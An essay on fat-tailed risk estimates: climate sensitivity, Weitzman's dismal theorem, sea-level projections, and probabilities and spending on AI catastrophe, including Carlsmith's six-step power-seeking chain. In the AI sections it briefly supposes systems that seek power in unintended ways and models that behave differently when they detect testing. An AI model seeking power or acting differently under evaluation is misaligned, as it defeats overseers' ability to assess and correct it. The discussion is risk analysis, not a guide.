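A bell curve has no upper end, so this one leaves a 0.4% chance that *f* is 1 or more, which would mean a runaway warming that Roe and Baker call unphysical. Values just below 1 are hardly more believable. Taken literally, the formula gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by more than 100°C. At such extremes, doubling the warming threshold only halves the chance of exceeding it, so the tail is fat in the strict sense. But no measurement supports this tail, which comes from assuming that *f* follows a bell curve all the way up to 1.

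Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, disputed Roe and Baker's conclusion that better knowledge of feedbacks would do little to narrow the range for sensitivity. Roe and Baker had noticed that the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5°C and 8°C hardly depends on how uncertain *f* is. Hannart and colleagues confirmed that this chance stays between 18% and 20% as the standard deviation of *f* rises from 0.10 to 0.20. But they argued that a fixed interval is a poor measure of spread, because greater uncertainty moves probability into the interval from below and out of it at the top. By the usual measures, the spread in sensitivity shrinks roughly in proportion to the spread in *f*.

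The formula supports Hannart and colleagues on this point. Halving the standard deviation of *f* to 0.065 narrows the 90% range from 2.1–8.6°C to 2.6–4.9°C. It cuts the chance of exceeding 4.5°C from 26% to 10%, and the chance of exceeding 8°C from 6% to 0.1%. Halving the uncertainty would be difficult for researchers, but it would proportionally reduce the probability of the most extreme values the most.

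The formula also assumes that feedbacks keep the same strength as the Earth warms. Roe and Armour tested what would happen if the feedbacks weakened. With the largest effect they could derive from published studies, the top of the range was still almost three times as far from the median as the bottom. Making the curve symmetrical would take an effect 20 times as large, but an effect less than twice as large would eliminate the tail above about 8°C. The lopsided shape is therefore well established, but the probabilities of extreme warming depend on much less certain details.

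### What four reports told their readers

The range of 1.5–4.5°C comes from a 1979 report by a US panel chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, point out that the panel did not try to estimate the probability that the true value lay inside that range. Later IPCC reports did estimate this probability.

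| Report | Best estimate | Main range | Treatment of high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | near 3°C | 1.5–4.5°C, with no stated probability | No probability for values above 4.5°C |
| AR4, 2007 | about 3°C | "likely" 2–4.5°C | Authors could not exclude values well above 4.5°C, but models with such values matched observations less well |
| AR5, 2013 | none, because lines of evidence disagreed | "likely" 1.5–4.5°C | "Very unlikely" to exceed 6°C (medium confidence) |
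| AR6, 2021 | 3°C | "likely" 2.5–4°C | "Very likely" 2–5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper limit |

AR5's "likely" range allowed up to a one-in-three chance that the true value was outside it, but didn't show how much of that chance was above 4.5°C, the top of the range. Someone who saw only this range could easily have taken 4.5°C as the worst case. AR5 gave part of the missing information by calling a sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", which still allowed up to a 10% chance.

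Such a reader would also have thought that nothing had changed since 1979, although the same two numbers now came with a probability and no longer with a best estimate. AR6 lowered the top of the "likely" range to 4°C, which looks reassuring unless one also knows that the report assigns lower confidence to its 5°C limit than to the other limits. People who read only the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements*, a short list of main findings, saw neither range, only the best estimate of 3°C and a statement that the range was narrower than in AR5.

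### Combining three kinds of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues did much of the work behind the narrower range. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Processes:** satellite observations and detailed models show how strong each feedback is, especially from clouds.
- **The historical record:** warming since the nineteenth century shows how the climate has responded to a partly known amount of heating.
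- **Past climates:** the world was 3–7°C colder at the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and 1–5°C warmer in a period about three million years ago.

For each kind of evidence, they worked out how probable that evidence would be if sensitivity were 2°C, 3°C, 4°C and so on. They then multiplied the results. A value that fits two kinds of evidence well and the third very badly ends up with a low probability, so the combined curve is narrower than any of the separate ones. The calculation gave a median of 3.1°C, a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3–4.7°C. (Strictly, these figures describe warming inferred from the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. The long-run figures are slightly higher.)

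They also listed what would have to be true for sensitivity to exceed 4.5°C, and a reader can judge this list without trusting the statistics. Cloud feedback would have to be stronger than the studies suggest. Pollution would need to have hidden an unusually large amount of warming, or the recent pattern of ocean temperatures would need to have delayed it. And dust and ice sheets would need to have cooled the ice-age world much less than expected, or feedbacks would have to be much weaker in cold climates.

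Multiplying in this way is valid only if the three kinds of evidence are independent, so that an error in one does not bias the others in the same direction. Sherwood and colleagues looked for shared errors and found that many would cancel out. The main exception was the pattern of ocean warming, because misunderstanding it could bias both the process and historical evidence. When they allowed for this, the 90% range from those two sources widened slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

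The researchers also recalculated the range with one body of evidence left out at a time. Without the ice-age evidence, the top of the 90% range rose from 4.7°C to 5.1°C. Without any evidence from past climates, it rose to 6.4°C. Most of the progress since AR5 was at the low end, where the chance of a sensitivity below 1.5°C became negligible. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C was 7% in the main calculation and as high as 18% in alternatives they considered plausible.

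### How the starting assumption changes the tail

The calculation also needs a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes before looking at the evidence. Treating every sensitivity between, say, 0 and 20°C as equally probable is a natural way to express ignorance, but it implies a 70% chance that sensitivity is above 6°C.

One could equally claim ignorance about the feedbacks and treat all values of their combined strength (measured as the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming) as equally probable. If every sensitivity is equally probable, a value of 10–20°C starts out five times as probable as a value of 2–4°C, but if every feedback strength is equally probable, it starts out one fifth as probable.

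Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, argued that the uniform prior on sensitivity was unacceptable and was responsible for much of the alarming tail in published estimates, many of which gave more than a 5% chance of exceeding 6°C. With what they regarded as reasonable assumptions, the long tail "simply disappears", and the value that sensitivity has a 5% chance of exceeding is close to 4°C. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, showed that many estimates calculated by informal methods also imply a prior, though an unstated one.

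Sherwood and colleagues, including Annan and Hargreaves, tried both a prior on feedbacks and a uniform prior on sensitivity. They preferred the prior on feedbacks, partly because the other requires the odd assumption that separate feedbacks tend to offset each other.

| Evidence used | 95th percentile, uniform prior on feedbacks | 95th percentile, uniform prior on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 4.7°C | 5.7°C |
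| No process evidence | 5.2°C | 6.9°C |

The prior matters more when there is less evidence, and more in the tail than in the middle of the distribution. With all the evidence included, changing the prior moved the median by only 0.4°C. A report that gives an upper limit should therefore also state the prior and show how far the limit moves under another one.

### Models that ran hot, and the dispute since 2025

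The climate models available for AR5 had sensitivities from 2.1°C to 4.7°C. The newer models available for AR6 were better, but their range was wider, from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. AR6 did not treat this spread as a probability range. It based its sensitivity range on the three kinds of evidence, then adjusted the models' temperature projections to fit that range and the warming observed so far. It still used models with high warming for storylines, which describe how an outcome could unfold without giving it a probability. A model that warms too fast can still show what a much hotter world would be like.

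New evidence has since called the lower part of AR6's "likely" range into question, though it does little to limit how high sensitivity could be. Since the start of the century, satellites have measured the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it gives off. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, split the trend in this imbalance into changes in absorbed sunlight and changes in outgoing heat. Models with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less failed to reproduce the observed changes.

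In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) used 239 runs of 30 models to examine both the average size of the energy imbalance and its trend. Models with sensitivities of 3–5°C matched the average best. Most models underestimated the trend, but they thought natural variation or errors in the models' inputs explained this better than a sensitivity that is too low. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues were less cautious in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*. According to IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, they expect 25% more warming than earlier estimates for a given path of emissions.

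Other work points to lower or mid-range values. A blog post by justdean, in *Climate Sensitivity*, describes a 2024 study by Cooper and colleagues that corrected the ice-age evidence to account for the geographical pattern of cooling and estimated sensitivity at 2.1–4.1°C. The correction matters for the upper tail because the ice age provides the strongest evidence against very high values. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) gives a theoretical estimate close to Charney's 3°C.

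More observations may not settle the upper limit of climate sensitivity soon. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulated what scientists would learn from future temperature and ocean measurements. If the true sensitivity is low, they may be able to establish this by the end of the century. If it is high, another 80 years of data would not be enough to estimate it well, because very high warming takes a very long time to develop.

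### AI estimates that multiply steps

Some of the most detailed estimates of AI catastrophe also come from a formula, though a simpler one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Carlsmith gave each a probability that assumed the earlier steps had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals (65%).
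2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power (40%).
6. The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

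Breaking a question up in this way shows where people disagree, but the final probability is very sensitive to small differences at each step. If someone gives each of six steps a probability of 0.7, the product is 12%. At 0.8 for each step it is 26%, and at 0.6 it is 5%. As with the feedback formula, equal changes in the inputs have unequal effects, since raising each probability from 0.7 to 0.8 moves the product twice as far as lowering it to 0.6. Two people who differ by only 0.2 on each step can therefore reach final probabilities that differ by a factor of more than five.

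The possible error in the final probability also depends on whether the errors in the steps are correlated. Suppose the correct probability for each step is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. If the errors are independent, high and low values mostly offset each other, and the product falls between 8% and 15% about four times in five. But someone who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them, perhaps because they believe that institutions generally cope well with new dangers. If all the errors run in the same direction, the correct product is either 5% or 26%, and its average rises from 12% to 15%.

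The choice of steps also affects the estimate. Adding steps tends to lower it, because people seldom give any step a probability close to 100%. People may also make the later steps too improbable, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. And a single chain leaves out any other routes to disaster. All three problems make the estimate too low. It could be too high, though, if the list omits a step at which people would probably notice the danger and stop it.

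Later work has tried to connect such estimates to evidence. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario using AI models' results on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers divide a plant into parts such as pumps and valves, look up how often each part fails, and calculate how often a combination of failures would damage the reactor.

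Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this method does not work directly for AI. A neural network does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change with retraining, and it may fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. They ask assessors to trace paths from a system's abilities to harm in society, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. For new or rare catastrophes, assessors choose broad bands for probability and severity, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, instead of exact figures. When the steps are this uncertain, a band reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure such as 5%, although choosing the band is still a matter of judgement.

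### Whether AI has independent lines of evidence

The three kinds of evidence about climate sensitivity all concern the same quantity, so researchers can check one against another, and agreement between them narrows the range. Researchers can't check Carlsmith's six steps against each other in this way, because each step is about a different event. For example, good evidence about whether people will build powerful systems does not correct a mistake about whether those systems will seek power.

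AI arguably has three comparable lines of evidence. Laboratory experiments on how training shapes a model's behaviour resemble the process evidence. The record of accidents and misuse among systems already in use resembles the historical record. The histories of other powerful technologies, and of more capable groups displacing less capable ones, could stand in for the evidence from past climates. These sources would tend to mislead for different reasons. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, today's systems may be too weak to cause the worst harms, and the historical comparisons may not fit. If all three pointed the same way, the agreement would therefore be hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

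The probability of catastrophe would depend heavily on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 10% and finds three pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If the three are independent, the probability rises to 47%. If they are the same evidence in three forms, it rises only to 18%. Counting the same reassuring evidence more than once would likewise make people too confident in safety.

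One argument against using this method for AI is that claims like "twice as likely" would have no agreed basis. Climate scientists can use physics to calculate how cold the ice age should have been if sensitivity were 5°C, but nobody has an agreed way to calculate how often we should expect today's models to deceive their testers if the chance of catastrophe were 50% instead of 1%. Without that calculation, the likelihoods of different pieces of evidence can't be multiplied together, and each person decides privately how much the evidence counts.

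The sources also share the assumption that future AI systems will resemble whatever people have studied so far. If that is wrong, experiments and accident records could mislead in the same direction. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testing gives only limited insight into hidden risks. Because there is so little direct evidence, estimates of AI catastrophe probably depend even more on the starting assumption than estimates of the upper tail of climate sensitivity do.

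The case against seems stronger for the overall probability than for particular steps, for which independent evidence may well exist. Benchmarks, security experts' attempts to misuse a model, and reports of real attacks all help show whether a system can help someone break into a power grid. There is almost no comparable evidence on whether a serious failure would permanently disempower humanity. Even if research fixed the probability of five of the six steps at exactly 0.8 each, leaving the last anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 would put the overall probability anywhere from 3% to 29%.

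## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the replies to it

Economists usually turn estimates of climate sensitivity into policy advice through cost-benefit analysis, which compares the expected loss from warming with the cost of preventing it. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that this method can fail when the probability distribution has a fat tail. His central result, the "dismal theorem", is that under certain assumptions, even a little guaranteed protection against the worst outcomes has unlimited value. Critics mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed the assumptions.

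### How the theorem works

The argument starts with an analyst who knows the average of a bell curve but has to estimate its spread (standard deviation). Suppose the analyst's prior, or starting assumption, treats every doubling of the spread as equally probable, so that a spread between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 100 and 200. Weitzman chose priors of this general kind because they do not depend on the units of measurement.

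The analyst then sees ten observations, all fairly close to the average. When a bell curve is already very wide, doubling its spread halves its height near the centre. Each observation therefore becomes half as probable, and the ten together become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable. So each time a large spread doubles, its probability falls by a factor of about 1,000. This steep decline is still a power law, because the factor stays the same however large the spread gets. With a hundred observations, the factor would be much larger but still constant.

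The outcomes have the same kind of tail as the spread. Any bell curve leaves a 16% chance of an outcome more than one spread below the average, so the chance of an outcome at least 50 units below the average is at least 16% of the chance that the spread is 50 or more. The chance of a bad outcome therefore can't fall faster than a power law either as the outcomes get more extreme. With the ten observations, the chance of an outcome at least five estimated spreads below the average is about 1 in 3,700. If the analyst had known the spread exactly, it would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

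The next step is to work out how much people value an extra unit of consumption when they have very little. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that halving someone's consumption multiplies the value of an extra unit by the same factor, however rich or poor they are. With a risk aversion of 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, that factor is four. After *h* halvings, an extra unit is worth 4ʰ times what it is worth today.

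Weitzman applied the bell curve to the logarithm of future consumption, which is the same as counting halvings. In the example, the chance of at least *h* halvings is proportional to 1/*h*¹⁰ when *h* is large. Multiplying this chance by 4ʰ gives the least that such outcomes can add to the expected value of an extra unit of consumption. Ignoring a constant factor, this minimum is about 0.0001 for 10 halvings, 0.1 for 20 and more than 100 million for 40. It grows without limit as *h* increases, so the expected value is infinite. If the analyst had known the spread, the probabilities would have fallen faster than 4ʰ grows, and the expected value would have been finite.

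This expected value is in effect a price for insurance, since it determines how much consumption a society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, notes that the economists John Geweke and Michael Schwarz had already worked out the main parts of the mathematics. Weitzman combined them and applied them to climate change.

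### The cap

Forty halvings would leave about a trillionth of today's consumption, too little for anyone to live on. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to the value of a statistical life. Economists infer this value from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. For example, if someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the implied value is $10 million.

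Studies of the value of a life put it at very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. Weitzman thought the multiple for a whole civilisation should be much higher, but did not know how much. If the multiple is λ and risk aversion is 2, the floor on consumption is 1/(1 + λ) of today's level, which is about 1% if λ is 100 and 0.1% if λ is 1,000. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much at the 1% floor as it is today, and about a million times as much at the 0.1% floor.

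For any fixed λ, the expected value of an extra unit is finite, and enough data will bring it close to its true level. But for any fixed amount of data, the expected value grows without limit as λ rises, which is the formal version of the dismal theorem. The cap therefore keeps the expected value finite but makes it depend on λ, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

Weitzman gave the example of a 0.5% chance of an event that ends all life. With λ at 1,000, it would be worth giving up 83% of consumption to avoid it. The same formulas give 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. For a probability *p*, the general rule when risk aversion is 2 is:

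share of consumption worth giving up = *p*λ / (1 + *p*λ)

### Where to cut off the tail

The second analyst's power law from the earlier example shows the same problem with simpler numbers. It gave a 2.3% chance of exceeding 6, and each doubling of the threshold divided that chance by eight. Suppose the quantity is warming in °C and damage is the cube of warming, so 3°C causes 27 units of damage and 6°C causes 216. The table shows how much warming above 6°C adds to the expected damage if the analyst ignores all warming beyond some cut-off.

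| Cut-off | Power law, damage grows with the cube | Power law, damage grows with the fourth power | Bell curve, damage grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 10 | 90 | 6.5 |
| 24°C | 20 | 270 | 6.5 |
| 60°C | 34 | 800 | 6.5 |

When damage grows with the cube of warming, warming below 6°C adds about 41 units to the total. The tail above 6°C therefore accounts for a fifth of the total with a cut-off of 12°C and almost half with a cut-off of 60°C. Under the bell curve, the cut-off makes no noticeable difference. Nobody expects 60°C of warming, but that doesn't help an analyst choose between 12°C and 24°C.

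An analyst could cap the damage instead of the warming. The whole tail would contribute about 15 units if 12°C of warming destroyed everything of value, since further warming would add no loss, and about 25 units if total loss occurred only at 24°C. Weitzman cited a study that gives some reason to put the point of total loss near 12°C. It found that after 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure to the heat would be fatal.

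### Thin and fat tails at different levels of greenhouse gas

In 2011 Weitzman used the fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves for climate sensitivity described earlier to calculate the eventual warming if greenhouse gases settled at various levels. The table gives these levels in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide.

| Greenhouse gases | More than 5°C, fat tail | More than 5°C, thin tail | More than 10°C, fat tail | More than 10°C, thin tail |
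|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | less than one in a billion |
| 700 ppm | 25% | 29% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 900 ppm | 52% | 51% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Weitzman saw in these figures a reason to hold concentrations down as insurance against catastrophe. One can also argue from them that tail shape matters less than the theorem suggests. Reducing concentrations from 700 to 500 ppm cuts the chance of warming of more than 5°C by 27 percentage points with the thin tail, but only by about 18 with the fat one. If 5°C would already be a disaster, the case for cutting emissions is stronger with the thin tail.

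### Objections to the statistics

The climate scientist James Annan objected to the first step of the theorem in a blog post, *Marty Weitzman* (2019). The step assumes that scientists draw observations from a distribution and estimate its spread. But climate sensitivity is a single unknown number, so there is no distribution to draw from. Each estimate comes with its own analysis of possible errors, and the resulting tail may be fat or thin.

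Weitzman had already said in the 2011 article that climate sensitivity was only a metaphor for a much wider set of uncertainties. The tail that matters is that of the final welfare loss, which also depends on emissions, damage and the value people place on that damage. This answer preserves the general idea but concedes Annan's point that the theorem cannot establish whether climate sensitivity has a fat tail.

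Millner found it unclear why the growth of consumption should have a single unknown spread at all, and pointed out that the fat tail comes from the prior. Another common way of expressing ignorance makes large spreads exponentially improbable, which removes the power law. (It does not remove the infinity if the underlying distribution is a bell curve, because the value of an extra unit then rises even faster with the spread.)

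In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) criticised the numbers Weitzman had used to show that the theorem mattered in practice. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies of climate sensitivity, which gave about a 5% chance of exceeding 7°C. He then raised the 7°C to 11.5°C to account for the carbon that warmer soils would release. He rounded this down to a 5% chance of more than 10°C, added a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Nordhaus replied that averaging the upper limits exaggerates the tail if the studies are even partly independent, because together they then support a narrower range than a typical study does alone.

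In response, Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, said the studies were better seen as different models than as repeated measurements. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 6.4°C, and Weitzman would find even a 2% chance disturbing. Later evidence has favoured Nordhaus on this point. In the main calculation by Sherwood and colleagues, the value with a 5% chance of being exceeded was 4.7°C. Weitzman's adjustment for soil carbon would raise that to 6.4°C, a little over half of the 11.5°C in his original calculation.

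### Objections to the infinite value

An infinite result also requires a particular relation between the tail and people's aversion to risk. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) concluded that such a result arises only under limited conditions. In a simplified version of the model, he applied the power law to consumption instead of to the number of halvings. Each halving of consumption then divides the probability by a fixed factor, which may be large enough to offset the rising value of an extra unit of consumption.

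To find out how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. Such falls were especially common in poor countries. But their frequency dropped so quickly with size that an infinite result would require risk aversion of at least about 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. A weakness of this evidence is that a country in crisis can usually import food or receive aid, whereas the world as a whole cannot.

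Nordhaus also showed that, if the loss has no cap, the usual formula would have a society spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, or far less. In a related objection in 2011, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that the value of an extra unit of consumption must have some upper bound, and that any such bound makes the result finite. Depending on the bound and on how fast damage grows, a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

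Weitzman did not insist on the infinity, which becomes a large finite number if the value is bounded. That number depends on the bound, and no evidence determines where the bound should be. Weitzman added that Nordhaus used the same formula for risk aversion in all his own models. If the formula is unreliable for extreme losses, the results of those models are also in doubt.

Millner disagreed that every bound was equally arbitrary. In one family of formulas, risk aversion disappears as consumption approaches zero, and a single parameter controls how soon. Raising the parameter from 0.001 to 1 reduces the value of an extra unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million, but above 1 the value hardly changes. So under some reasonable formulas, fat tails do not dominate. Choosing a formula requires judging how bad a catastrophe would be for society, which Millner considers the real question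 behind the theorem.

Studying individual preferences may not settle that question either. Millner showed that even if every person assigns a finite loss to catastrophe, society's total loss can be infinite, because a few extremely risk-averse people dominate the sum.

### Objections to the policy conclusions

Several economists pointed out that the theorem concerns only the first extra unit of protection. An infinite value for that unit means a society should buy some protection, but further units are worth less, so the best total may be modest. Millner replied that this assumes people can send consumption to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions only changes the odds, and catastrophe may remain possible whatever we do. With a standard damage formula and the temperature tail from Roe and Baker's feedback model, the problem then has no finite answer if risk aversion is above 1.5.

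Nordhaus also argued that so many hazards could meet the theorem's conditions that anyone who accepted it would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman called this guilt by association. He replied that only about half a dozen other hazards seemed serious, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and that we should not ignore climate change just because they might need similar analysis. He also thought we know more about some hazards than others. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, for instance, but nobody has seen what happens when greenhouse gases rise this fast.

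Another reply was that society could wait, learn how bad the warming will be, and then correct course. Weitzman answered that carbon dioxide leaves the air too slowly for this. If its concentration peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 ppm after a century and about 500 ppm after a thousand years.

### The 10% chance of 6°C

Under the theorem's assumptions, the calculated value of protection can depend almost entirely on the cap. The theorem does not show that catastrophe is probable or that a society should spend everything it has on prevention. Weitzman explicitly rejected the second conclusion and stressed in his reply to Nordhaus that the worst outcomes would probably never happen.

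Gernot Wagner and Weitzman made a different claim in their popular 2015 book, *Climate Shock*. They warned of a roughly 10% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 6°C. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reprints their table, which gives an 11% chance if greenhouse gases settle at 700 ppm, compared with 3% at 550 ppm and 17% at 800 ppm.

The 10% figure depends mainly on how high concentrations rise and on a part of the sensitivity curve that scientists understand fairly well, and it depends little on fat tails. At 700 ppm, warming exceeds 6°C if climate sensitivity is above about 4.5°C, which was then the top of the IPCC's "likely" range. Weitzman's two curves from 2011 agree at that point, both giving a 14–15% chance of exceeding 6°C. The main calculation by Sherwood and colleagues would reduce the 10% figure to about 7%.

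A reader who sees only "a 10% chance of 6°C" won't know that the figure rests on an assumption about emissions, or that such warming would take centuries. Readers who associate the figure with the dismal theorem may also dismiss it because they think it depends on speculative mathematics. A safer version would be: "If greenhouse gases settle at 700 ppm, we think there is about a 10% chance of eventually exceeding 6°C."

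### What scientists owe their readers

Frank, a philosopher, asked whether economists who advise governments have a duty to include fat tails. He started from advisers' obligations to state their uncertainty honestly and to consider what happens if they are wrong. If the evidence permits both a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model, wrongly choosing the fat tail would waste money, but wrongly choosing the thin tail could contribute to a catastrophe. Frank therefore thinks that advisers may be obliged to use the fat tail, with some cap on the loss.

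The choice can greatly change the advice. Frank cites a 2011 calculation by Simon Dietz, who used a standard climate-economics model and capped losses at 99% of consumption. Under one set of assumptions, the average estimate of damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $445, with a 90% range from $21 to $1,862. A US government group, which discounted future losses more heavily, got about $43 from the same model. The group had decided against Weitzman's approach, partly because economists disagreed about it and partly because its results varied so much with the assumptions.

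Frank admits that the argument is weakest on how to weigh the consequences of an error against the evidence when one model has somewhat better support. An adviser who picks the more alarming model also makes a value judgement on the reader's behalf, which the reader may not notice.

An adviser can avoid this by giving each model a weight and averaging the probabilities. If the fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves for climate sensitivity are equally credible, the chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7%, half the fat-tailed curve's 1.4% but still thousands of times the thin-tailed curve's estimate. Weitzman made the same point with two experts, one who says a house needs full fire insurance and one who says it needs none. A homeowner who trusts them equally should not toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance would cost much more than buying it unnecessarily.

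### Whether the theorem applies to human extinction

The first step of the theorem does not apply to human extinction, because a yes-or-no event has no tail for uncertainty to fatten. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should generally act as if it were 10%.

The second step also fits extinction poorly. Millner observed that the theorem and most replies to it represent catastrophe as extreme poverty and leave out population size. If everyone is dead, nobody is left to value an extra unit of consumption. If welfare is instead added up over everyone who ever lives, the loss from extinction is all the welfare that people would otherwise have had. That loss is finite unless the future contains unlimited welfare. If it does, any probability of extinction above zero gives an infinite expected loss, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example, whatever the shape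 of the tail.

Fat tails could still matter for AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone. The death toll has a natural limit of about eight billion, the number of people alive, while warming has no equivalent limit. An insurer can further limit its own exposure by setting a maximum payment in the policy, but victims or governments then bear the remaining losses.

For extinction, the theorem's cap is more useful than its infinite result, because the rule for what share of consumption is worth giving up already describes an event that either happens or doesn't. The table applies this rule to three probabilities.

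| Chance of extinction | Share worth giving up if λ is 100 | If λ is 1,000 | If λ is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

At a probability of 0.01%, prevention is worth anything from a small expense to half of everything, depending on λ. At 10%, the share is above 90% in every column, so λ makes little difference. Two people who disagree about spending on AI risk should therefore first find out whether their probabilities differ. However, these figures are for removing the whole risk at once, which nobody knows how to do.

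### How much to spend on AI risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a society in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. The society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption.

Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption in exchange for a 1% chance of extinction. This is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, consumption must first grow about 55-fold, so the society should use AI for about 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, growth of a little over 50% is enough, so the society should stop after four or five years, when the total risk is about 4%. The probabilities are the same in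 both cases and neither has a fat tail. The answers differ because consumption is valued differently, a choice that also changes the answer in Millner's analysis.

Jones also found that people should accept more risk from AI if it might greatly reduce deaths from other causes, because the possible benefits would then include saved lives.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year could be justified, even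 if people alive today place no value on future generations.

That would be about $300 billion a year in the United States, or around $900 per person. At $10 million per life, $900 is worth spending if it lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 11,000. If the total risk from AI is 1%, each year's spending would have to remove roughly a hundredth of that risk to be worthwhile. This seems modest, but there is little evidence about how much safety a given sum would buy, and spending that had no effect on the risk would be wasted however high the probability of extinction was.

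## Ice sheets and sea level: asking experts for what models leave out

The value of preventing a catastrophe depends on its probability, but the models used to estimate that probability sometimes leave out the most dangerous process. Sea-level projections had this problem for decades. Melting the whole Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by about 7 metres, and a collapse in West Antarctica would add more than 3. Models have long been able to simulate surface melting, but they were much worse at simulating glaciers that start to slide faster into the ocean. Climate scientists first left this process out, then described it in caveats, and later asked experts to estimate it. Nearly every probability of AI catastrophe also comes from expert judgement.

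### A range that readers took for a maximum

In AR4, the IPCC (2007) projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, depending on emissions. These figures were in a column headed "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in the German delegation at the meeting that approved the summary, explained the figures on the blog RealClimate (2007). In the warmest scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warmer water and 12 cm from mountain glaciers. The ice sheets subtracted 3 cm because, in the models, extra snow in Antarctica outweighed melting in Greenland. The IPCC then added 3 cm for the faster ice flow observed between 1993 and 2003, assuming it would continue at the same rate. These two figures cancelled out, so the ice sheets added nothing to the total of 40 cm.

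The projection would change under other assumptions about ice flow. It would fall by 2 cm if the recent acceleration was temporary. If ice flow kept increasing in proportion to temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm. The summary warned that "larger values cannot be excluded" and said that nobody knew enough to assess how likely any of these possibilities was or to give an upper limit.

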